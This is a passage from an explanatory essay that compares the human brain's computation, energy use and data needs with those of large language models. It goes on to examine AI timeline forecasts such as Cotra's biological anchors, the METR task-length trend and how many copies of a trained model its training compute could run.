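Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed about that rate. But each firing, or spike, takes energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumed an average between 0.1 and 1. Since the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

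In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse needs one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. In real synapses, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allowed 40 operations for this alone. A full model must also calculate when each neuron fires and how its synapses change with learning. Allowing about 100 operations per spike raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

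Other methods give similar figures. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain's capacity for internal communication with that of computers and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Physics also suggests an upper limit of about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, because the brain uses 20 watts and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

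Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's abilities. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are necessary at under 10%, but stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of a small worm since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

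### Lifetimes of computation in a training run

Over 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, Carlsmith's central figure amounts to

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

and his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives lifetime totals of between 10²² and 10²⁶.

Training compute is easier to calculate. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes four:

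training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. The research institute Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ in its database of such figures. Many developers don't publish the numbers of weights and tokens, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from benchmark scores. The benchmark method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even the most reliable entries in the database may be off by a factor of three, and the speculative ones by a factor of about 30.

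| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Brain lifetimes at 10¹⁵ per second | Brain lifetimes across Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 0.2 to 2,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 0.4 to 3,800 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 | 0.6 to 6,400 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025, speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 | 1.5 to 15,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5 to 50,000 |
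| Most Claude models of 2026 | at most 10²⁶ | at most 100 | at most 1 to 10,000 |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026, though developers may have run larger ones without publishing the figures. The last row comes from a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The forum user backslashN relayed it in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adding that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows training on text. Someone replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's very largest models used more.

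According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain equals almost three years of growth. But the most capable models don't always have the largest training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT model used to be roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern, but it used fewer. The Claude models of 2026 can do far more than Grok 4 could, and most of them used at most a fifth as much computation. The number of brain lifetimes in a training run therefore partly reflects how good developers were at training models at the time.

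Carlsmith's central estimate implies that brains learn with much less computation than machines, but a language model covers far more subjects than any one person. Training Grok 4 took about 500 brain lifetimes of computation, so if it had the knowledge of 500 different specialists, it would have used one lifetime for each. That comparison overstates the model's efficiency, because all 500 specialists would have learned the same basics as children, and a network needs to learn those only once. If the basics took up half of each lifetime, the 500 specialists would represent about 250 lifetimes of distinct learning. A brain's total also includes the computation for walking, seeing and keeping the body alive, as well as ten years or so of sleep.

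The two totals also count slightly different things. Carlsmith thought that operations on 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for a brain, while Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as an 8-bit one. The lifetime total also leaves out evolution. The uncertainty about how much computation a brain needs matters more than these differences. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, Grok 4 used only five lifetimes' worth of computation, which its breadth could easily justify. If a brain needs 10²¹, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ operations, and Grok 4 used 1/2,000 of that.

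After training, a language model can use less computation per word than a brain. People speak at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 a second, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second a brain uses 3 × 10¹⁴ per word. The largest Llama 3 model uses two operations per weight per token, or about 10¹² per word, which is 300 times less. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the model's advantage is only threefold. The advantage can also disappear when a model writes hundreds of words of private reasoning for every word of its answer, as recent models sometimes do.

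### Connections and knowledge

Hinton argued that language models have a better learning algorithm than the brain by comparing a trillion connections in a model with 100 trillion in a brain. Most of the brain has little to do with language, though. The cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 16 billion neurons, and the classic language areas make up roughly 6% of it. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, these areas have between 1 and 10 trillion connections. This is a rough count, and people store much of what they know about the world in other areas, but much of the hundredfold gap may come from counting connections that are used for other things.

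The remaining gap is weak evidence about the brain's learning algorithm, because people receive so little text. Suppose someone has heard and read 500 million words by middle age. At 3.7 bits per token, the average in the experiment by Merrill and colleagues, those words contain about 300 megabytes of information. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain's synapses can store 59 to 590 terabytes, assuming 4.7 bits per synapse. Someone who remembered every word perfectly would therefore fill less than a hundred-thousandth of that space. Knowledge per synapse would be very low however good the algorithm was.

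A language model has the opposite problem. At the same rate, Llama 3's training text contains about 7 terabytes of information, but its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up only 0.8 terabytes. The model can't store all of the text word for word, so training has to compress the text.

An artificial network with too many connections and too little text would also look inefficient by this measure. By the formula of Kim and colleagues, a huge model trained on little text does only slightly better than a small one, so it knows far less per weight, although both learn by backpropagation. Knowledge per connection therefore depends heavily on how much there was to learn. (The surplus of synapses in the visual cortex probably has a further cause, the lack of weight sharing.)

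### What each kind of hardware makes expensive

A human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull. Every connection takes up space and needs energy, and every spike uses more energy. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the average neuron has about 6,000 synapses and receives about 4,200 spikes a second, but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. The brain saves energy by leaving most of its connections idle at any moment.

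Graphics processors, the chips that train most large models, save much less work than brains do when units are inactive. They work fastest when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and multiplying by zero usually takes them as long as any other multiplication. By Carlsmith's figures, a program that updated every synapse in the brain once a millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, at least 1,000 times the number of spikes that arrive at synapses in that time. Developers can avoid some of this waste, for example by using a mixture of experts. Otherwise a model may carry out many operations that contribute almost nothing, which makes its total look larger compared with a brain's.

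The other weakness of graphics processors is memory. A processor has to fetch each weight from separate memory chips, whereas a synapse holds its own strength. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of main memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second from it, so reading all the weights of a model with 10 billion one-byte weights takes 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.04 milliseconds at 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the average speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. With a single user, the chip would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

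Companies get around this by batching, which here means processing many users' requests together so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

energy per token = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy for the work on each request, and k is the energy for loading the weights. If m is 1 and k is 100, a single request costs 101 units of energy per token, while a batch of 100 costs 2. Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next word. A brain needs no such arrangement and couldn't use one, because it has only one stream of experience to process.

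Arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of what a machine can do. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 performs about half as many operations a second as a brain needs, but storing as much information as the brain's synapses would take between 740 and 7,400 H100s. In a survey of 170 AI chips and systems, Olin-Ammentorp found none with more than 288 gigabytes of memory. Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of hardware progress. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

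Learning from a single stream has disadvantages for a brain. Small batches use data efficiently according to the formulas of McCandlish and colleagues, but those formulas assume that the examples are independent. A child who spends an afternoon on a beach gets thousands of views of sand and sea, then perhaps none for a week. Learning in this order makes catastrophic forgetting more likely. A brain can't shuffle its experience as developers shuffle training data, so it needs other ways to protect old memories, perhaps including replay during sleep. But it can use what it has just learned straight away.

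These constraints could explain much of the difference in the totals even if brains and machines had equally good learning rules. A brain can have a huge number of rarely used connections because an idle synapse uses little energy. In a machine, arithmetic is fast and memory is expensive, so it makes sense to have fewer weights and use each one as often as possible.

### Energy for words and for learning

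People often point out that a brain runs on 20 watts while a single AI chip uses hundreds. Olin-Ammentorp argues that a fair comparison has to take account of how much work each one does in that time. At 200 words a minute, a speaker's brain uses

20 joules per second / 3.3 words per second = 6 joules per word

He compared this with a public benchmark of 12 language models running on recent Nvidia chips, and the models used less energy per word.

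Two of his assumptions favour the brain. He allowed two tokens per English word, although the usual average is about one and a third, which overstates the energy that the models use per word. He also assumed that the person talks without a pause. Someone who says 10,000 words a day uses about 170 joules of brain energy per word, because the brain uses nearly as much energy during silence as during speech, whereas chips can serve other users between one user's requests.

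Other assumptions favour the machines. Olin-Ammentorp counted all the energy the brain uses as energy for speech, including what it spends on sight, balance and breathing, on the grounds that a person can't switch these off. The models' low figures also depend on large batches, so a robot with its own model and no other users would use much more energy per word. Cooling and other equipment can add a lot to the energy the chips use. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by about 2.4 to cover them. The amount of thought behind each word also varies. A person may think for an hour before writing one sentence, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

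The brain still uses less energy per operation than most chips. Olin-Ammentorp multiplied the number of synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes a second and divided by 20 watts to get between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the chips in his survey fall below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or exceed it. He expects digital multiplication to become as energy-efficient as synapses within about a decade if current trends continue. Even on less efficient hardware, models can use less energy per word than the brain because they need far fewer operations for each word.

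The brain uses far less energy to learn. It uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 32 years, or about 5.6 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, some 56,000 times as much. At Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computation, the training took 500 times as many operations, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the whole body, around 100 watts, and finds that 25 years of human life take as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights.

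Millions of people could use the trained model, though. Divided among 10 million users, the energy used to train Grok 4 comes to 31 kilowatt-hours each, about as much as a brain uses in two months. Sharing the model doesn't make the learning itself more efficient, but it makes energy less of an obstacle to using such models than it seems from the total.

Machines also use the energy much faster. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain would take 16,000 years to perform Grok 4's training computation. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, which 100,000 chips could complete in about 100 days. A brain cannot add hardware to finish sooner.

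Which side leads depends on the quantity:

| Quantity | Leader | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Machines | about 100 trillion synapses, perhaps 1 to 10 trillion for language | about 0.4 to 1 trillion weights in a large language model |
| Data for language | Brains | 100 million words by age 13 | 11 trillion words (Llama 3) |
| Data for simple vision | Roughly even | a newborn chick's first days | a similar number of images |
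| Computation to learn | Probably brains | 10²⁴ operations in 32 years (range 10²² to 10²⁶) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Computation per word | Probably machines | 3 × 10¹⁴ operations | 10¹² (largest Llama 3 model) |
| Energy to learn | Brains | 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years | 310,000 megawatt-hours (Grok 4) |
| Energy per word | Machines, with large batches | 6 joules while speaking | less than 6 joules |
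| Calendar time to learn | Machines | decades | months |

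## What the differences do to timelines

A 300-fold difference in efficiency between brains and machines shifts a forecast by only about two to five years, because the effective computing power behind the best AI models grows by a large factor every year. Most forecasts shouldn't adjust for the difference at all, because they extrapolate from the past performance of artificial networks, which already includes the benefits of weight sharing and backpropagation.

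### Turning a factor into years

Forecasters often measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If a better algorithm lets developers train the same model with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even without new chips.

Suppose effective compute is now C and grows g-fold every year, and AI of a given ability requires R. Developers reach R after t years, where

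C × gᵗ = R, so t = log(R/C) / log(g)

If that AI turns out to need F times less, the date moves earlier by

years = log(F) / log(g)

If it needs F times more, the date moves later by the same amount.

An influential 2020 forecast expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth since then has been about 10.7-fold a year, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A 316-fold difference (2.5 orders of magnitude) equals 2.5/0.556 = 4.5 years of growth at the first rate and 2.5/1.029 = 2.4 years at the second.

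| Efficiency factor | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 316 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 5.8 |

The formula assumes steady growth. If growth changes, the time an efficiency gain saves depends on the growth rate shortly before the AI would otherwise have arrived, because the gain removes the last part of the wait. Suppose the AI needs 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have now, and growth stays at 10.7-fold a year for five years, then drops to 1.5-fold because money or electricity runs short. The AI arrives after 21 years. If it needs 2.5 orders of magnitude less compute, it arrives after seven years, which is 14 years sooner. If growth sped up instead, for example because AI systems were doing much of the research, the same reduction would save less than the 2.4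 years it saves under steady growth.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The 2020 forecast is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation asked Cotra to find out when human-level AI would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and then when developers could afford that much. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that could raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. As Epoch AI explains, the method treats computation as the key bottleneck, which turns a question about dates into one about a measurable quantity.

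Cotra's main estimates come from the formula

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The first term, the computation a model needs to run at human speed, is based on an estimate for the brain. Cotra, like Carlsmith, took 10¹⁵ operations a second as the central estimate. Cotra then raised it tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain.

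The second term, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be judged within about a second, while a decision about running a company might take years. Cotra called this the biggest source of uncertainty and used three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

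The number of examples depends on the number of parameters. Existing networks of a given type perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, so Cotra divided 10¹⁶ by about 30 to get 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A formula fitted to real networks then gave the number of examples. For the short horizon, the result is about

10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ operations

Three other estimates use different biological quantities. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs by the age of 32, and the evolution anchor starts from all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

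The conversion formula shows what each estimate implies if effective compute grows steadily from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
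| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates come from a much simpler calculation than Cotra's forecast, which combined all the anchors into one probability distribution, allowed for the chance that none of them would be enough, and let spending growth slow. The median of that forecast was in the early 2050s. The later dates in the last column are also hard to believe. Reaching 10⁴¹ by 2037 would take about five billion times as much physical computation as GPT-3 used, on top of the algorithmic progress.

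The table shows that an efficiency factor matters little compared with the rest of the model. Going from the short horizon to the long one adds seven orders of magnitude, or 13 years at the slower growth rate. Cotra said in an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that the estimate of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. An error of 2.5 is small compared with that range.

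Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the anchors as limits on the plausible dates. Training compute has already passed the median of the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, while the world economy is still growing far more slowly than 30% a year. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Adjusted for five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, that is about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms, or ten times the lifetime median.

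### How much worse than the brain

The software engineer David Schneider-Joseph summarises Cotra's view of how artificial neural networks compare with the brain as "~2.5 OOM worse", give or take one order of magnitude (OOM). When deriving the training requirements, Cotra uses two different adjustments rather than a single factor of that size. Cotra assumes that the model needs ten times as much compute to run as a brain, which raises the training requirement about a hundredfold because a larger model also needs more data. For the lifetime anchor, the adjustment is about a thousandfold, a figure chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". The 2.5 OOM in the summary, or about 300-fold, falls between these two effects on training compute.

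Some of the evidence for these adjustments came from outside computing. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. A dialysis machine uses up to 1,000 times as much energy as a kidney. Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but take about 10,000 times as long to recover the energy used to make them. A graphics chip of the time performed perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as many operations per joule as a brain. Cotra inferred that inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and take 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources to make. Running a model is like using an invention and training a model is like making one, so Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor more.

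Schneider-Joseph objects that kidneys and leaves have little to do with machine learning. Alexander quoted the objection in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it. The same comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later, which is a serious problem for a number meant to describe the algorithms of 2020. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed, about 30% a year, 20 years of progress comes to a factor of 190, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. An estimate that would have been the same in 2000 and 2020 must therefore have had a large error relative to its size in at least one of those years.

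The adjustments had some support from machine learning. One reply to Schneider-Joseph was that Cotra had also judged how impressive existing networks were compared with animals of similar brain size. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra pointed out that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. These figures describe the algorithms of the time, but they measure how much data the algorithms used rather than their overall efficiency. Direct comparisons on the same task, like the one between newborn chicks and vision transformers, would be better evidence than comparisons of artificial organs with natural ones.

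Even if the objection is entirely right, a hundredfold error in the training requirement shifts the date by only 3.6 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, while the forecast now looks about 20 years too late.

### Why the forecast came out late

Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. John Crox had compared the assumptions behind such forecasts with Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025. Spending on AI and the price of computation were close to what Cotra expected, but algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 100 takes almost 18 years at the slower rate and just over four at the faster one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between the forecast 3.6-fold growth and the actual 10.7-fold growth. Most of the rest comes from longer training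 runs, which the forecast left out.

Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody can directly optimise a system that doesn't yet exist, and warned that this part of the model had received the least attention. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to Schneider-Joseph, the 2020 paper also found halving times of 25 days to six months on other tasks, mostly harder ones.

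Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran it with Epoch AI's growth rates, the median became 2030. So one can correct most of the error without changing the model's assumptions about the brain.

In one of the less forgiving replies to the review, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that social pressure may have largely fixed the conclusion in advance. On this view, a better figure for algorithms would have led to changes to other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander answered that the 2020 paper was nearly the only evidence available, which left little room for such choices. Ngo pointed out that when Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, none of the five or so stated reasons was simply faster algorithmic progress. That shows that the model could give earlier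 dates in several ways, but not that anyone chose the inputs to get a particular date.

Another reader asked whether progress on hard tasks would also slow once researchers had found the easy improvements. Alexander was unsure. Reaching a fixed level of ability more cheaply surely gets harder with time, but the frontier keeps moving to new tasks, where easy improvements may remain. The answer affects the growth rate in the conversion formula, so it could easily affect the date more than any comparison with the brain does.

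### Counting the same advantage twice

If backpropagation is F times as efficient as whatever the brain uses, a model's score on a test depends on F × C, where C is its training compute. Nobody knows F, but forecasters who extrapolate scores don't need it, because they plot the scores of real models against C and the curve already includes F's effect.

For example, suppose models score 60 with 10²⁵ operations and 70 with 10²⁶, and each further tenfold increase adds 10 points. The trend then predicts a score of 90 at 10²⁸. If a forecaster learns that backpropagation is 1,000 times as efficient as the brain's method and therefore moves that prediction to 10²⁵ operations, the new forecast contradicts the measured score of 60.

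An advantage over the brain can easily seem like new information that should shorten a forecast. In the online discussion *how do short-timeliners reason about the differences between brain and AI?*, a participant inferred that because the brain relies on local signals, machines could overtake it without a similar variety of structures. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks AI must wait until researchers have copied those structures, but it gives no reason to bring forward a date that came from a trend.

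The same error can also make forecasts too late. Language models need far more text than children do, but the models whose scores make up the trend had this handicap too, so adding years for it would count it twice.

A forecast that starts from the brain needs an efficiency factor, but only for what measurements on machines don't already include. The lifetime anchor uses only the brain's total lifetime computation, so its factor has to cover everything else, including the learning rule, the data, the hardware and what evolution built in. If backpropagation made machines 100 times as efficient overall, it would be right to divide the compute requirement by 100.

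Cotra's brain-sized networks take only their operations per second from the brain. Their ratio of computation to parameters comes from real artificial networks, which already share weights, and their amount of data comes from networks trained by backpropagation. Dividing the parameters by 100 because of weight sharing, or the data because of exact gradients, would therefore count those advantages twice, even here. The estimate that a transformative model must run on 10¹⁶ operations a second could legitimately change.

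That estimate matters a lot because it affects the training requirement twice. If 10¹³ were enough, the requirement would fall by about six orders of magnitude, which would shorten the timeline by 11 years at the slower growth rate and six at the faster one. Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a model running on 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations a second would be enough, since this would make human designs much more efficient than natural selection's. Yet the largest Llama 3 model uses only about 4 × 10¹² operations a second when it produces words as fast as a person speaks. Neither it nor its successors have transformed the economy in Cotra's sense, so we don't yet know whether a model that small could. Hinton's claim that a trillion connections can do more than 100 trillion would affect a forecast most through this estimate, if it held for general ability as well as factual knowledge.

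Trends also fail when conditions change. A new learning rule that needed far less data would be an advantage that past models did not have, so a forecaster would be right to add it to the trend. A shortage of text would make models' need for large amounts of data a greater handicap. A trend measured on tasks with quick, easily obtained feedback, such as programming, may not reflect a weakness in tasks where examples are rare. In each case the forecaster has to argue that the future will differ from the period the trend covers, and the differences between machines and brains are not evidence that it will.

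Comparisons with the brain can also help estimate how long growth will last. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that describes the subject as very important for timelines, gives a hypothetical example in which the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency. Hardware that matches the brain should then have roughly that much room left to improve. If the brain is already close to the limits, such hardware has little room left. This question concerns g in the conversion formula, so it involves no double counting.

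### Yudkowsky's objection to anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that the amount of computation evolution or a brain uses gives little information about how much AI will need, because developers will find ways of using computation that the forecast doesn't account for. If the 2020 approach would succeed only in the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find a better one first.

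If Yudkowsky is right, correcting an anchored forecast for backpropagation or weight sharing can't make it reliable, because the starting figure is uninformative. His argument also limits how far anyone can trust a trend, since past data don't include unforeseen methods, but it doesn't justify double counting.

The disagreement is now about whether such a change has happened. Alexander concluded that it had not. He thought the most likely candidate was test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before answering and sped up progress from about 2024, but he considered its effect too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that test-time compute and reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning were exactly the kind of change he had in mind. He had never meant that AI would have to abandon deep learning, and had written at the time that even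 a better mixture of experts could upset the calculation.

Yudkowsky's reading of his own argument is the better one, and his expectation of an earlier date has held up well. It is less clear that new uses of computation are why the date moved earlier, because Crox's correction brings it to 2030 using only the growth of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency, both of which were already in Cotra's model. Alexander also defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, leaving a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That cancellation explains why the extreme anchors did little harm, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is reliable.

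### Birds and aircraft

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, compared predicting AI with predicting powered flight. A forecaster in 1900 would have done better to compare the power-to-weight ratio of engines with that of birds than to argue that aircraft were a long way off because nobody understood how birds stay up for so long without flapping their wings. Engineers could get an aircraft into the air without understanding this.

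Kokotajlo argued against the claim that AI must be far away because brains have some property that nobody can reproduce, such as learning from little data. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who broadly agreed with Kokotajlo, said that anyone making this claim would have to show that the property is necessary and that it won't arrive soon after everything else is in place.

The analogy also gives a reason not to count a machine's advantages twice. Petrol stores a great deal of energy, and a propeller can spin faster than a wing can flap. But an engineer who had measured the thrust and weight of a whole aircraft wouldn't add a bonus for either, since the measurements already include their effects. Likewise, a trend in model performance already includes the benefit of backpropagation.

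The main weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that physics gives the thrust an aircraft needs, while no known equation gives the computation that general intelligence needs. Kokotajlo later decided that data efficiency mattered more to whether AI arrives early than he had first thought. A network that needs more data takes more computation to train, and developers will not have much more computation in the next few years. AI that arrives soon must therefore either learn efficiently or manage with the amount of data its developers have the computation to process.

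Shah and Kokotajlo then compared their own versions of Cotra's model. They agreed about birds and brains, and both put all the weight on short horizons, but Shah got a median of 2041 and Kokotajlo 2031 because they had also changed other inputs. That ten-year gap is more than twice the effect of a 316-fold efficiency factor at the growth Cotra expected.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Alexander. Models descended from Cotra's, including the rerun that gives 2030, still rely on brain comparisons, because their estimate of the computation AI requires comes from her biological anchors. Kokotajlo has credited Cotra's report with moving his expectation from around 2050 to around 2030. To get there, he kept its framework of growing effective compute but replaced its biological estimates of the required computation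 with his own.

Many recent forecasts rely instead on a measure developed by the research organisation METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need for them. In February 2026, Alexander estimated that AI matched people on tasks of about six hours, and that this length was doubling every five months. The AI Futures team, which produced AI 2027, guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development substantially once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. The length would have to double 4.3 times to reach 120 hours, or three working weeks, and 6.4 times to reach 500 hours, or about three working months. If the doubling time holds, AI would reach those lengths between late 2027 and late 2028.

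This forecast uses people only to measure task difficulty. It doesn't use synapse counts or estimates of the brain's operations per second, so none of its terms depend on weight sharing or backpropagation. Its main weakness is that METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software work, where the brain's advantage in learning from few examples matters least.

Much of the remaining difference in dates arises because forecasts set different requirements for what AI must be able to do. Alexander attributes Epoch AI's later forecast, in the 2040s, to its focus on when AI will automate the entire economy. Full automation also depends on the last few tasks that are hard to automate and on how willing people are to hand over their work.

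## Copies of a trained model and the speed of capability gains

Past trends in model performance already reflect the benefits of backpropagation and weight sharing. They reflect little of the effect of AI systems doing most AI research, because until recently people did nearly all of it. Copying could matter most at that stage. The chips that trained a model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a developer that builds one good AI researcher soon has a huge workforce.

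How much extra copies of a model speed up AI progress depends mainly on whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. The speedup seems to come more from better models than from more copies, though the published evidence hardly separates the two.

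### Counting the copies

Educating the thousandth researcher takes about as many years as educating the first, and a company that wants more good researchers usually has to hire them away from another employer. A trained model is a file, so running another copy requires only more chips. Developers can copy their best model and ignore the rest. They can also have it read a project's documents once, save its state, and start a hundred copies from that state, each to pursue a different idea.

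Two formulas give the number of copies. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating a token takes about two. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, the computation that trained it could therefore generate

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

With 15 trillion training tokens, as for Llama 3, that comes to 45 trillion tokens. Suppose a person's work is equivalent to 10 tokens a second, two to three times the speed of speech, for 2,000 hours a year. That makes 10 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 72 million tokens a year, so the compute used for training is enough for 625,000 person-years of work.

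If training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 copies day and night for the next 100 days. Each copy would work 2,400 hours in that time, or 1.2 working years.

The number of weights cancels out, so the result depends only on the amount of training data. A language model's training budget is enough to run many copies partly because the model learns inefficiently. If a model could learn to do the same work from 100 million words, read once, its training budget would be enough for only 400 million tokens, or less than six person-years. The developers could still run as many copies, because they would still own the chips. The training budget is only a convenient measure of how many chips a developer is likely to have.

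### What the count leaves out

The weakest assumption is that 10 tokens a second equal one person's work. A model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once. If matching one person takes 100 tokens a second instead of 10, the estimate falls from 625,000 person-years to 62,500.

A model uses about as much computation to read a token as to write one, and an agent that repairs software reads far more than it writes. Long texts also require extra computation for attention, which the figure of two operations per weight leaves out. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, because they spend more of their time waiting for weights from memory. If they perform only a fifth as much arithmetic per second as in training, the estimate falls from 62,500 person-years to 12,500. Serving customers and running experiments also require some of the same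 chips.

Some omissions make the estimate understate what the copies could do. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute without adding to D, so the compute used in training may be enough to generate more than 3D tokens. If the hardware can generate text quickly enough, developers could also run fewer, faster copies, such as 52,000 at 100 tokens a second instead of 520,000 at 10, which helps when tasks must be done in sequence.

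These corrections don't account for ability. A model that loses track of a project after a day can't replace somebody who runs a project for a year, however many copies are available. The count is therefore most useful for a future model that can do a researcher's job. The number of copies of such a model would exceed the staff of any AI company, even after large deductions.

### When research speeds itself up

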